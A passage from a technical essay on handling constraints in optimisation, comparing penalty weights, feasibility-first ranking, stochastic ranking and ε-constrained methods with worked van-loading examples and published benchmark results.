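| Weight | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Volume | 8 | +3 | 12 | −4 |
| Driving hours | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

With a single weight of 5, the optimiser overfills the van but respects the other two limits. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the rule that a single weight must exceed every Lagrange multiplier, which here means it must be above 8 to protect all three limits. With separate weights, the limit on driving hours is the least protected, even though breaking it brings the smallest gain. Raising the weight on volume further would not change this.

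The threshold also depends on how the grader combines violations. If it penalizes only the largest one, a load that is 1% over all three limits gains 12 points, the sum of the three separate gains, but is penalized for a single violation. The weight must therefore exceed 12.

### What a very large weight costs

For many optimisers, a huge weight makes good solutions harder to find, so a weight of a million can be a bad choice even though it would be above almost all of these thresholds.

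*Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh, 2026) studies the problem of choosing exactly k points in a network with as few links between them as possible. Many solvers add or remove one point at a time, so to swap one point for another they have to pass through a selection with k − 1 or k + 1 points. A squared penalty adds one full penalty weight to the score of that selection. Simulated annealing, one such solver, accepts a step that worsens the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At a temperature of 5, it accepts a step that worsens the score by 5 about 37% of the time. If the step worsens the score by 50, it accepts only about one in 22,000, so it gets stuck at the first decent feasible solution it reaches.

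How much a high penalty weight hurts the search depends a good deal on the solver. One test used 270 instances and fixed weights high enough to guarantee that the best score belongs to the best feasible solution. Simulated annealing found that solution in only 1.9% to 8.5% of instances, depending on which of two kinds of penalty it used and the number of samples. A simple greedy method that used no penalty found it in 17.8%. MQLib, a library that picks a suitable method for each instance, found it in 94.4% with one kind of penalty and 97.4% with the other.

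Alessandroni and colleagues found a similar pattern on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, specialised hardware for this type of problem. As they raised the weight, the solutions went from almost all infeasible to almost all feasible. When they raised it further, the feasible solutions got worse on average. A standard formula for a safe weight gave values between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰, several orders of magnitude too high.

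Large weights also shrink the differences between feasible candidates relative to the full range of scores. At a penalty weight of a million, B scores about −2 million, while A and D score 30 and 12. If the optimiser rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, the gap between A and D shrinks to 0.000009, and an optimiser that chooses parents in proportion to these scores will pick A and D almost equally often. *Characterizing QUBO Reformulations of the Max-k-Cut Problem for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports this compression for a quantum algorithm. With a weight close to the threshold, scores ran from −14 to 14. With a large weight chosen carelessly, they ran from −102 to 12.8, and the landscape had many more local optima.

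When a penalty is very large, rounding can remove differences in the objective. Double-precision numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so if two candidates each have a penalty of 10¹⁷ and their objectives are 30 and 37, they get the same score.

A large penalty weight can slow gradient-based solvers. It makes a squared penalty very steep across the constraint boundary, while the penalty stays nearly flat along it. A step short enough for the steep direction then makes hardly any progress along the boundary.

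These effects of scale don't apply to an optimiser that uses only the order of the scores, except that rounding can turn a clear order into a tie. Sander's loop uses only the order when it checks whether a new solver's total beats the champion's. For such an optimiser, weights of 20 and a million are equivalent on the van batch. But the ranking itself can still cause trouble, because Coello Coello warns that a high penalty quickly pushes the population into the interior of the feasible region. The population then has difficulty getting back to the boundary, where the best solution often lies, or crossing to a separate feasible region.

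### Keeping the weight just above the threshold

The usual advice is the *minimum penalty rule*, which Coello Coello describes as setting the penalty just high enough to keep infeasible solutions from being optimal. For the van batch, that means a weight slightly above 3.5.

A weight slightly above break-even guarantees a feasible winner only if the optimiser finds the best score. At a weight of 3.6, for example, A scores 30 and B scores 29.8, so a run that misses A will probably return B. Alessandroni and colleagues point out that approximate solvers can still return infeasible answers at a weight that would be enough for an exact solver. The weight therefore needs some margin above break-even, and a weaker optimiser probably needs a larger one.

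The threshold is also hard to calculate. The break-even formula contains the objective value of the best feasible candidate, which is what the search is trying to find. Kužel and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient squared weight for their network problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every large case. Alessandroni and colleagues prove a similar result for solvers that sample at random, even if an approximate answer is enough.

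In practice, people estimate a weight and adjust it. One way is to start from a weight that is certainly high enough, such as the 60 in the depot example, and halve it until too many answers are infeasible. Each halving takes another run of the solver, so a starting weight a million times too high needs about 20 runs.

Another starting point is the size of a typical change in the objective. *Constrained Optimization of Higher-Order Cluster-Expansion Hamiltonians for Alloys Using Simulated Bifurcation* (2026) estimates how much the objective changes, on average, when the candidate changes slightly. It then sets the weight so that the penalty for the smallest possible violation, one atom too many or too few, is about as large. For the van, if adding a typical box raises the value by 5 and the smallest violation is 1, the first guess is a weight of about 5. That is above 3.5, but this rule of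 thumb comes with no guarantee.

### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive weights

A *fixed weight* stays the same throughout the run, so scores from the first hour are comparable with scores from the last. Anyone auditing the grader has only one number to check, but that number has to suit both early and late batches. More elaborate fixed schemes can become unwieldy. Coello Coello describes one by Homaifar and colleagues that uses different weights for different levels of violation and needs 30 settings for six constraints with two levels each.

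A *scheduled weight* follows a preset formula, usually one that rises with time. In Joines and Houck's version, which Coello Coello also covers, the weight at generation t is (C × t)^α, with C = 0.5 and α equal to 1 or 2. If the van's optimiser used this formula with α = 1 and kept the same four loads, A would rank above B after generation 7, and the full ranking would match feasibility-first ranking after generation 38. With α = 2, these changes would happen after generations 3 and 8.

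Raising the penalty weight during the run lets the search explore freely at first and enforces the constraints later. Runarsson and Yao expect this to work when the best solution without constraints is close to the best one with them. If the two are far apart, the low early weight leads the population away from the feasible region, and the population may never return. The weight is also lowest when feasible candidates tend to have their worst objective values and most need protection from being outranked by infeasible ones.

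An *adaptive weight* responds to what the run has found so far. The simplest rule in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* is to multiply the weight by 5 or 10 whenever the solver returns an infeasible answer, and then solve again. A more refined method keeps a squared penalty but adds a linear term with its own weight, λ. For the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the score becomes

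x² + λ(1 − x) + w(1 − x)²

After each solve, the method updates λ from the remaining violation:

new λ = old λ + 2w × (1 − x)

The *augmented Lagrangian* method corrects λ after each solve. With λ = 0 and w = 1, the first solve gives x = 0.5, which raises λ to 1. The second gives x = 0.75 and raises λ to 1.5, and the third gives x = 0.875. The violation halves each time while w stays at 1, and λ approaches the Lagrange multiplier, 2.

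Kužel and colleagues used the same update for their network problem, but replaced 1 − x with the shortfall in the number of chosen points. They also raised the squared weight a little after each round and stopped when the solver returned exactly k points. With this method, simulated annealing found the best solution in all 270 instances, after an average of 3.8 rounds. One of the fixed schemes set both the linear and squared weights to 25.9. Here the linear weight ended at almost the same value, 25.4 on average, but the squared weight averaged only 0.12. This suggests that the large squared weight caused most of the harm in the fixed scheme.

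The result is strong, but it comes from one type of problem with a single equality constraint, and the method started with a good value for λ, taken from the greedy solution. The method can also overshoot. The number of chosen points sometimes alternated between k − 1 and k + 1, with λ swinging further each time. The remedy was to average the last two estimates of λ and then hold it fixed.

Each of those rounds is a complete run of the solver, which would take a lot of computation if a run meant thousands of calls to a language model. Other adaptive methods change the penalty during a single run, as some vehicle-routing solvers do. Farmani and Wright (2003), in *Self-Adaptive Fitness Formulation for Constrained Optimization*, set the penalty from the current population in two stages. In the van batch, the first stage would subtract 7 points from B's score to bring it level with A, equivalent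 to the break-even weight of 3.5. The second would lower B's score to 12, level with D, the worst load in the batch. Infeasible candidates with smaller violations lose less, so C would stay well above D. Farmani and Wright report finding the optimum on eleven standard test problems without tuning any settings. They deliberately let slightly infeasible candidates with good objectives keep good scores, so the method suits a search score but not an acceptance test.

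Changing the weight during a run makes saved scores out of date. Suppose the grader stores B's score of 33 at a weight of 2 and later raises the weight to 4. B's score should now be 29, but if the program database still lists it as 33, B will still rank above A. The database should store the objective and the violation separately so that the grader can recalculate every score when the weight changes.

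### Signs of a bad weight in a run log

Most of these problems do not show up in a log that records only the final score. Logging the objective, the violation of each constraint and the current weight for every candidate reveals several patterns.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The top-scoring candidate is infeasible, generation after generation | Weight too low |
| The best score rises while the best feasible objective stays the same | Weight too low |
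| Most of the leading candidates break the same constraint | That constraint's weight is too low, or its units make the violation look small |
| The leaders' violation is small but never reaches zero, and roughly halves when the weight doubles | Squared penalty |
| Nearly every candidate is feasible from early on, and the objective hardly improves | Weight possibly too high |
| Infeasible scores run into the millions while feasible ones differ by a few points | Weight too high for an optimiser that uses the size of the scores |
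| A second run at half the weight finds as many feasible candidates, with better objectives | Weight probably too high |

Google's guide warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore penalties, and the first pattern could also explain some of these cases. If the penalty weight is too low, an optimiser that takes the penalty fully into account will still select infeasible solutions.

Signs that the weight is too high are less conclusive than signs that it is too low. A run can also stall because the optimiser is weak or has already found the best solution, so comparing it with a second run at half the weight is a more useful test. One pair of runs can differ by chance, so it's worth repeating both if the gap is small.

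The log can also be used to calculate what the weight should have been. Each infeasible candidate has a break-even weight, which is its objective minus the best feasible objective, all divided by its violation. The largest of these is the lowest weight at which a feasible candidate would have won. For the four van loads it is 3.5, so a weight of 2 in the log would explain why B won. The next run may turn up an infeasible candidate with a higher break-even weight, so the new weight should be some way above this figure.

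## Ranking feasible candidates first

Feasibility-first ranking needs no penalty weight, but the search may stall because every slightly infeasible candidate ranks below the worst feasible one. Two later methods, stochastic ranking and the ε-constrained method, try to keep some of these slightly infeasible candidates without using a penalty weight.

### Deb's three rules

Deb designed the method for genetic algorithms that choose parents by tournament. The algorithm draws two candidates at random, keeps the better one, and repeats this until it has enough parents for the next generation. Each tournament applies the feasibility-first order as three rules, which Deb credits to David Goldberg:

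1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible candidates, the better objective wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the smaller violation wins.

Even without a penalty weight, the constraints need a common scale, because rule 3 compares total violations. Deb divides each constraint by its limit.

Deb also writes the rules as a single score. When minimising, it is

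F(x) = f(x) if x is feasible, and f_max + v(x) if it is not

where f_max is the objective of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, or zero if there is none. When maximising, the violation comes off the worst feasible objective instead. In the van batch that objective is D's 12, so C scores 11 and B scores 10, and the order is A, D, C, B, as it should be.

These scores are valid only for the batch that produced them. Suppose the optimiser finds A, B and C first. The worst feasible value is A's 30, so C, which is infeasible, scores 29. If the optimiser then finds a feasible candidate D that scores 12, a program database that still lists C at 29 will rank C above D, which breaks rule 1. To avoid this, the grader has to rescore everything whenever the worst feasible candidate changes, or use a fixed reference value.

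### Score bands

If the optimiser can sort pairs of numbers, the two-part key is enough. Many frameworks accept only one number, and then the grader can give feasible and infeasible candidates separate bands of scores. When maximising, it needs a number L that no feasible objective can fall below:

score(x) = f(x) if x is feasible, and L − 1 − v(x) if it is not

A load's value can't be negative, so L = 0 works for the van. A and D keep their scores of 30 and 12, while C gets −2 and B gets −3. The method doesn't need an upper limit on the objective here. For a minimisation problem, it needs an upper limit on the objective value of any feasible candidate instead of a lower one.

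The extra 1 protects against rounding. Without it, if L were 1,000, a violation of 10⁻¹⁴ would vanish in double precision, and the infeasible candidate would tie with a feasible one.

A wrong value of L causes errors that are easy to miss. Suppose the haulier starts subtracting fuel costs, and a feasible load scores −5 and now ranks below both overweight loads. The grader should stop with an error if a feasible objective falls below L.

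Some optimisers expect scores between 0 and 1, which requires an upper limit U as well. One way to do this is

score(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (f(x) − L) / (U − L) if x is feasible, and 0.5 / (1 + v(x)) if it is not

With all the boxes together worth 90, A scores 0.667, D 0.567, C 0.25 and B 0.167, and a crashed program can score 0. If U is only a guess and the grader caps scores at 1, every candidate that beats the guess scores 1, so the search can't rank those candidates against each other.

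Published formulas can have the same fault. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011), in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, give a version of Powell and Skolnick's method for minimisation in which a feasible candidate scores f(x) and an infeasible one scores 1 plus a multiple of its violation. Feasible candidates are certain to score better only if no feasible objective value exceeds 1, though Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello write that they always do. In Deb's welded beam problem, which minimises cost, the best known design costs about 2.38. Under this formula, a beam that barely breaks a constraint would score just over 1 and rank ahead of every feasible design. The shift in scores that Deb describes for the same method avoids the problem.

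### Breaking ties between infeasible candidates

Deb's rules leave two infeasible candidates tied if their violations are equal. It seems natural to break the tie with the objective, which gives a full lexicographic order, by violation and then by objective.

This small change can make it impossible to rank candidates by a single numerical score. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no real-valued score reproduces a full lexicographic order when both quantities vary continuously. To see why, suppose such a score exists and that candidates with objectives of 0 and 1 are possible at every level of violation.

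- At each level of violation, the candidate with objective 1 must outscore the one with objective 0, so there is a gap between their two scores.
- Gaps at different levels can't overlap, because every candidate with a smaller violation outscores every candidate with a larger one.
- Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of violation has a fraction of its own.
- It is possible to number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it is impossible to number all the points of a continuous range that way. There are too few fractions for all the levels.

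Deb's rules avoid this problem because they ignore the objective when comparing infeasible candidates. Only the zero-violation level needs a range of scores. Every other level needs just one score, so all the scores fit in the two bands.

The problem also disappears if violations are whole numbers and the objective is bounded. Values in the van problem run from 0 to 90, so f − 91v gives the full lexicographic order. This is ordinary penalty scoring with a very large weight, and the weight would have to grow without limit as the steps in violation became finer. Computers store only finitely many numbers, so Debreu's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a single 64-bit score still can't preserve every distinction between pairs of 64-bit numbers. An optimiser that compares candidates two at a time avoids this problem because it doesn't need a single score.

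Ties between infeasible candidates matter more in some problems than in others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) considers a path to a target, where the risk is the portion of the path inside an unsafe region and the cost is the path's length. A penalty method takes a shortcut through the region. Minimising risk first and length second gives the shortest path that avoids the region, as would a hard constraint of zero risk. If the target lay inside the region, no path would be feasible, and many might share the lowest risk. The full lexicographic order would pick the shortest of these, while Deb's rules would rank them equally.

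### What Deb's experiments found

Deb ran the method on nine minimisation problems, 50 times each from different starting populations. On the crescent-shaped problem, where Powell and Skolnick's method sometimes failed to find a feasible solution, 58% of the runs with Deb's rules ended within 1% of the optimum. By about generation 25, more than 90% of the population was feasible, compared with less than half with Powell and Skolnick's method at a penalty weight of 1.

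Another problem had five variables and 38 constraints. All 50 runs of Deb's best version beat the solution that earlier work had reported as optimal, with a best value of −1.9146 against −1.9051. Powell and Skolnick's method did about as well as Deb's basic version when its penalty weight was large, and much worse when the weight was small. So a good weight would have matched Deb's rules on this problem, but the rules had the advantage of not needing a weight to be tuned.

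Deb compared the results for six of the problems with published results. Two of those comparisons are with penalty methods that Michalewicz had tested using about the same number of evaluations, roughly 350,000 per run.

| Problem | Optimum | Penalty method: best, median, worst | Deb's rules: best, median, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 variables, 4 constraints | 680.630 | 680.642, 680.718, 680.955 | 680.634, 680.642, 680.651 |
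| 10 variables, 8 constraints | 24.306 | 24.690, 29.258, 36.060 | 24.372, 24.409, 25.075 |

The difference in the second row is large, even though Deb's worst value comes from 50 runs and the penalty method's from only 10. The rules did less well on a problem with three equality constraints, where only 19 of 50 runs came within 1% of the optimum, even with a tolerance of 0.001.

These comparisons changed more than the scoring rule, because Deb also used a different genetic algorithm. On the welded beam problem, most of the improvement must have come from the way the algorithm stored and bred candidates. With a penalty weight of 1 and candidates stored as bit strings, 3 of 50 runs came within 10% of the best known cost of 2.38, and 13 found nothing feasible. With Deb's rules and candidates stored as decimal numbers, the longest runs all came within 0.1%. Deb also tried the rules with bit strings.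 No run came within 50% of the best known cost, and the best beam cost 3.82, which was worse than the penalty method's best run with bit strings.

The rules alone did not keep the population varied enough, so Deb added *niching*, which restricts tournaments between feasible candidates. Two feasible candidates compete only if they are close together, meaning that the root mean square of their differences, each measured as a fraction of that variable's range, is less than 0.1. If the opponent is too far away, the algorithm draws another. If it has tried a quarter of the population without finding a close one, the candidate wins without a contest. A mediocre candidate in an unexplored part of the feasible region can therefore survive.

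With niching, 28 of 50 runs on the welded beam problem came within 1% of the best known cost. Niching made no difference on the problem with 10 variables, where the large improvement came from random mutation. Niching is harder to use in an optimiser that writes programs, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two programs.

### The first feasible region wins

The main objection to feasibility-first ranking is that it pulls the search towards whichever feasible region it finds first. Deb describes this mechanism for large penalty weights on the welded beam. Once one candidate becomes feasible, it has a big advantage over the infeasible ones, and the population soon gathers around it. In most of the runs with large weights, the final cost was more than 50% away from the best known.

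Deb's rules give the first feasible candidate the same advantage. In a population of 80, it wins every tournament it enters, so its copies roughly double in the next generation. If breeding left the copies unchanged, they would make up 96% of the population after eight generations. Breeding slows this takeover, but the runs lasted 500 generations. Niching preserves variety only among feasible candidates, so it doesn't protect a good candidate that is slightly infeasible.

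Runarsson and Yao use the term "overpenalisation" for always ranking feasible candidates first. They argue that it works especially badly when the feasible region is split into several pieces by infeasible areas.

Experience with the rules supports the objection. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) lists them among the most popular techniques in bio-inspired algorithms. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, who cover dozens of optimisers that use the rules, name premature convergence as the main drawback. Many of these optimisers include a remedy, such as extra mutation, several populations, or regular replacement of the worst candidates with random ones.

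*REFINE* (2026) makes the objection for search over text. It evolves written strategies for sorting security alerts, and a strategy is feasible only if its recall is 1.0, so that it catches every real threat. A strategy with a recall of 0.875 may need only one more rule, but it can't reach 1.0 through a series of small improvements, because the next edit either fixes it or drops it to 0.75. *REFINE* objects that the standard ranking treats 0.875 and 0.75 as equivalent. That is a fair criticism of a grader that ties all infeasible candidates for last place, but Deb's third rule would rank 0.875 higher. The objection still applies in part to Deb's rules, because they rank both strategies below any feasible one, however poor, so a small population may soon lose them both.

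### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao reply to the objection by letting the objective decide some comparisons at random. Their method, *stochastic ranking*, sorts the population as follows:

1. Put the candidates in a random order.
2. Go down the list comparing neighbours. If both are feasible, compare their objectives.
3. If at least one is infeasible, compare objectives with probability P, and otherwise compare violations.
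4. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order.
5. Repeat the sweep until a whole sweep makes no swaps, or until the number of sweeps equals the number of candidates.

With P = 0, this is feasibility-first ranking. With P = 1, the constraints have no effect. Runarsson and Yao mainly used 0.45.

When B and A are neighbours, B ranks ahead with probability 0.45 because its cargo is worth more, and A ranks ahead with probability 0.55 because it fits. The size of the difference in value doesn't matter. If B were worth 1,000, its probability would still be 0.45, whereas under penalty scoring it would easily beat A. D and A are both feasible, so A always beats D.

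The small bias of 0.45 against 0.55 adds up over many comparisons. A candidate that wins each comparison with probability 0.45 has a 31% chance of winning most of 25 comparisons, and about an 8% chance of winning most of 199. Infeasible candidates with good objective values therefore survive in moderate numbers.

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 standard problems, with 30 runs on each. Their optimiser kept the top 30 of 200 candidates in each generation and ran for up to 350,000 evaluations. Every run found the optimum on six of the problems. The results were better than those of the best earlier method on all but one problem, although the earlier method had used four times as many evaluations.

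They also ran the same optimiser with P = 0, which is the most direct test of the objection because only the ranking rule changed. Feasibility-first ranking did worse on six problems and about as well on the other seven. Four of the six have equality constraints, which confine the feasible candidates to a thin surface.

Another of the six has a feasible region made up of 729 separate spheres, but its best feasible point is also its best point without any constraints. Any rule that gives credit for objective value would therefore do well on it, so it offers little support for the argument about crossing infeasible ground.

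In another controlled comparison, Runarsson and Yao ran the same optimiser with a rising penalty weight, using two schedules from Joines and Houck. The weight grows with the generation number in the slower schedule and with its square in the faster one. Stochastic ranking did better than the slower schedule on 10 of the 13 problems, and the faster schedule clearly beat stochastic ranking on only one. Both schedules came from earlier work, so a weight tuned to each problem might have done better.

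Stochastic ranking also has a parameter to set, P, and a small change in it can greatly affect the results. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs found a feasible solution. Above 0.5, feasible solutions became very hard to find.

Because the comparisons are random, the same batch can also come out in a different order each time. An infeasible candidate may rank first, and the best feasible one may drop out. A program that uses stochastic ranking should store the best feasible candidate separately and record the random seed so that an auditor can repeat the run.

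### The ε-constrained method

A grader can also relax the constraints at the start of a run and tighten them later. In the *ε-constrained method*, Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, set a threshold ε and compare two candidates like this:

- If both violations are at most ε, the better objective wins.
- If the violations are equal, the better objective wins.
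- Otherwise, the smaller violation wins.

With ε = 0, this is the full lexicographic order. The threshold is separate from the tolerance, which still determines what counts as feasible at the end. The van batch gives three different rankings.

| Threshold ε | Loads compared by value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, D | A, D, C, B |
| 1 | A, C, D | C, A, D, B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | B, C, A, D |

In the basic version, the threshold starts at the violation of a candidate about a fifth of the way down the initial population, counting from the smallest violation. It then falls according to

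ε(t) = ε(0) × (1 − t/T)^c

where t is the generation and c sets the shape of the curve. From generation T onwards, which was halfway through the run in Takahama and Sakai's tests, the threshold is zero.

One of their test problems shows why this helps with equality constraints. The task is to minimise x² + (y − 1)² subject to y = x². The feasible points form a curve, which a random guess will almost never hit. Without the constraint, the minimum is at x = 0, y = 1, where the violation is 1. For any violation threshold ε up to 0.5, the best allowed points have y = 0.5 and x² = 0.5 − ε, with an objective of 0.75 − ε.

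| Threshold ε | Best allowed x | Best allowed y | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | ±0.632 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0 | ±0.707 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

As the threshold shrinks, the best allowed point moves steadily towards the true solution, so the population can follow it. If the threshold were zero from the start, the population would first have to find some point on the curve and then move along the curve without leaving it.

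The formula also helps to check the published result. Takahama and Sakai report an objective of 0.7499 in every run, slightly better than the true optimum of 0.75. They give their tolerance as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another. Only 0.0001 fits, since 0.75 − 0.0001 is exactly 0.7499, which means the optimiser used all of the tolerance.

How fast the threshold shrinks also matters. Takahama and Sakai's improved version lowers it faster once nearly all the candidates are within it. On four problems with equality constraints, this cut the average number of evaluations needed by 24% to 57%, and all 25 runs on each problem still succeeded. But with a slightly more aggressive setting, 6 of 25 runs on one problem failed.

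Takahama and Sakai also compared their results with Runarsson and Yao's on these four problems. On the hardest one, every run of the ε-constrained method reached the optimum of about 0.054. Stochastic ranking had a median of 0.057 and a worst result of 0.439, even though it was allowed 350,000 evaluations and the ε-constrained method only 200,000. But the two teams used different optimisers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the ranking. Runarsson and Yao later improved their optimiser by adding a mutation step similar to the one in Takahama and Sakai's.

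Takahama and Sakai write that many constrained problems can be solved with the threshold held at zero, which amounts to ranking feasible candidates first. Relaxing the threshold is mainly useful for problems with equality constraints, the kind on which feasibility-first ranking performed poorly in Runarsson and Yao's test.

Shrinking thresholds are still in use. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) sets its threshold from the violations of the current leading candidates. With 100 such candidates, the threshold starts at the 80th smallest violation, falls to the 20th smallest by halfway through the run, and becomes zero after 80% of the evaluations. According to *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), most newer methods for constrained problems with several objectives build on penalties, stochastic ranking and shrinking thresholds.

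### Head-to-head comparisons

In *Comparison of Constraint-Handling Techniques for Metaheuristic Optimization*, He, Fan and colleagues ran six methods with the same optimiser on one problem, minimising the cost of a pressure vessel. The lowest possible cost is about 6,060. They averaged the gap between the best cost found so far and this optimum over all 10,000 iterations, then over 20 runs.

| Method | Average gap |
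|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking | 169.3 |
| ε-constrained | 171.9 |
| Feasibility-first | 310.2 |
| Rising penalty weight | 317.8 |
| Fixed penalty weight | 322.6 |
| Barrier function | 421.3 |

Feasibility-first ranking beat the penalty methods by only 2% to 4%. No figure is given for the spread between runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The two relaxed methods did much better. All six methods could reach the optimum within 10,000 iterations, so the table mostly compares how quickly they got close.

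The result for the ε-constrained method is hard to interpret. He et al. list a threshold of 1 and no schedule for reducing it. Under their formulas, a vessel of the optimal size would pass that threshold with both plates 0.0625 inches thick, although the constraints require about 0.77 and 0.38 inches. Such a vessel would cost a small fraction of 6,060, and the average gap would be in the thousands. They must have reduced the threshold or rescaled the constraints, but they report neither.

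Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello summarise several other comparisons, and no method wins them all.

| Optimiser | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational evolutionary algorithm | Fixed penalty and feasibility-first | Penalty slightly better, with a weight set for each problem |
| Ant colony | Stochastic ranking and traditional penalties | Stochastic ranking better, but short of feasible solutions on some problems |
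| Estimation of distribution with local search | Feasibility-first and stochastic ranking | Feasibility-first better |
| Evolutionary programming with two populations | Feasibility-first and stochastic ranking | No clear winner |
| Artificial bee colony | ε-constrained and an earlier feasibility-first version | ε-constrained better, with a shrinking tolerance added as well |

An ε-constrained optimiser had the best overall results in a 2006 competition on 24 problems. It also used gradients to move infeasible candidates towards the feasible region, and Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello stress that its success depended heavily on that step.

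The clearest success for lexicographic methods comes from coal processing and blending, an industrial problem with many competing constraints. In *Preliminary Study on Solving Coal Processing and Blending Problems Using Lexicographic Ordering*, Schellenberg, Li and Michalewicz (2017) tried several methods that compare candidates by one criterion at a time in a fixed order. Two of them found feasible solutions repeatedly and outperformed the best penalty method. The researchers argue that scaling the constraints can't remove a penalty function's unwanted biases, and that it is better to choose a bias deliberately.

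This result supports lexicographic comparison more than it supports Deb's rules. When feasible candidates are rare, most comparisons are between two infeasible ones, and for these Deb's third rule adds up the scaled violations, as a penalty function does. If the constraints compete, fixing one can break another and leave the total almost unchanged. Ranking the constraints by importance gives the search an order in which to fix them. For a problem like this, changing how the grader ranks infeasible candidates may therefore help more than putting the feasible ones on top.

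### What these benchmarks can settle

The most useful comparisons keep the optimiser fixed and change only the ranking rule. Runarsson and Yao did this by comparing P = 0, which is strict feasibility-first ranking, with P = 0.45. Their results are good evidence that strict ranking can hurt performance when the feasible region is very thin, and equally good evidence that it often does no harm, since it did about as well on seven of the 13 problems.

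It is much harder to show that penalties are worse in general. A penalty method can match the alternatives when its weight is well chosen, as it did on Deb's problem with 38 constraints, but a bad weight can make it worse than almost any of them. A benchmark with a fixed weight therefore partly measures how well the weight was chosen. If the experimenters tune the weight for each problem, they should count the tuning runs in the method's total computation, but few of these comparisons do.

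The papers also share many test problems, so their results are not fully independent evidence. Six of Deb's nine problems are among Runarsson and Yao's 13, and so are all four of Takahama and Sakai's. A method refined on the same functions for years may suit those functions particularly well.

In nearly all of these problems, a solution is a short list of numbers, a small change usually has a small effect, and an evaluation takes a fraction of a second. When the candidates are programs, one edit can change the output completely, and evaluations are slow. If each evaluation took the 120 seconds that Sander's programs are allowed, a single run of 350,000 evaluations would take about 486 days. A search limited to a few hundred candidates may end before its population converges on the wrong region, or it may get stuck after ten candidates because the first feasible program was a poor starting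 point.

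## Deciding whether infeasible candidates should earn partial credit

Partial credit for infeasible candidates can lead a search to a better feasible candidate, or it can draw the search permanently away from the feasible region. Even a search over eleven numbers can show both effects.

### A gap in the feasible region

Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the objective is to make the number as large as possible. Only 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 are feasible, so the right answer is 8. A candidate's violation is its distance to the nearest feasible number. The optimiser starts at 0, checks the numbers one above and one below, and moves only if one of them scores higher.

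| Number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score at penalty weight 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Score at penalty weight 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Under feasibility-first ranking, the optimiser climbs to 3 and stops, because 4 is infeasible. It also stops there at a penalty weight of 2. At a weight of 0.5, every step up raises the score, so the optimiser crosses the gap, passes 8 and ends at 10, which is infeasible.

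No fixed penalty weight makes the optimiser stop at 8. Stepping from 3 to 4 adds 1 to both the objective and the violation, as does stepping from 8 to 9. Both steps improve the score if the weight is below 1, and neither does if it is above 1. Any weight above 1 does give 8 the best score of the eleven numbers, but this optimiser then can't reach it.

At a weight of 0.5, the program can still return 8 if it separately records the best feasible candidate so far. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) proposes a genetic algorithm that keeps its best feasible candidate in the population for the same reason.

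Raising the weight later in the run also works. If the weight goes from 0.5 to 2 once the optimiser has reached 10, candidates 10, 9 and 8 now score 6, 7 and 8, so the optimiser moves back to 8. But if the weight rises while the optimiser is still at 4, it goes back to 3. Keeping a record avoids this timing problem, but the record can hold only candidates that the search has visited. A search that jumped from 6 to 9 would skip 8, so it would need the higher weight as well.

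Objective credit got the optimiser across the gap. Violation credit alone would have sent it from 4 back to 3, the nearest feasible number. Venkatraman and Yen's algorithm, which ignores the objective until it finds a feasible candidate, may have had a similar problem. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that it converged too early on some test problems, and they attribute this to its approaching the feasible region without considering the objective.

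Whether there is a gap depends on which moves the optimiser can make. If it could move in steps of four, it would go straight from 3 to 7 without needing partial credit for the numbers in between.

Greenfield and Aleti describe a similar trap in *On Pathological Fitness Landscapes for Constrained Combinatorial Optimization*, where three software components are assigned to three devices. Only six of the 27 assignments are feasible. Three of them put the first and last components on device 2 and score 1. The other three put the first on device 1 and the last on device 3, and score 4. Moving only one of those two components breaks a constraint. So if a search starts with only the score-1 assignments, discards infeasible candidates and changes one component at a time, it never reaches the better ones.

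The trap also exists in larger versions. With ten devices, a random starting population of 100 misses the good region more than a third of the time. If each component has a 5% chance of moving to a random device, the two necessary changes happen together about once in 40,000 attempts. Each change on its own happens about once in 200, so keeping a candidate with only one of them would help a lot. Greenfield and Aleti instead recommend a wider range of mutations, especially ones that make several changes at once.

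### How much time partial credit saves or wastes

Runtime theory studies how many candidates an optimiser tries, on average, before finding the best one. Suppose there are 20 switches, the objective is the number switched on, and a setting is infeasible if exactly 18 or 19 are on. At each attempt, the optimiser flips each switch with probability 1/20 and keeps the new setting if it is at least as good as the old one.

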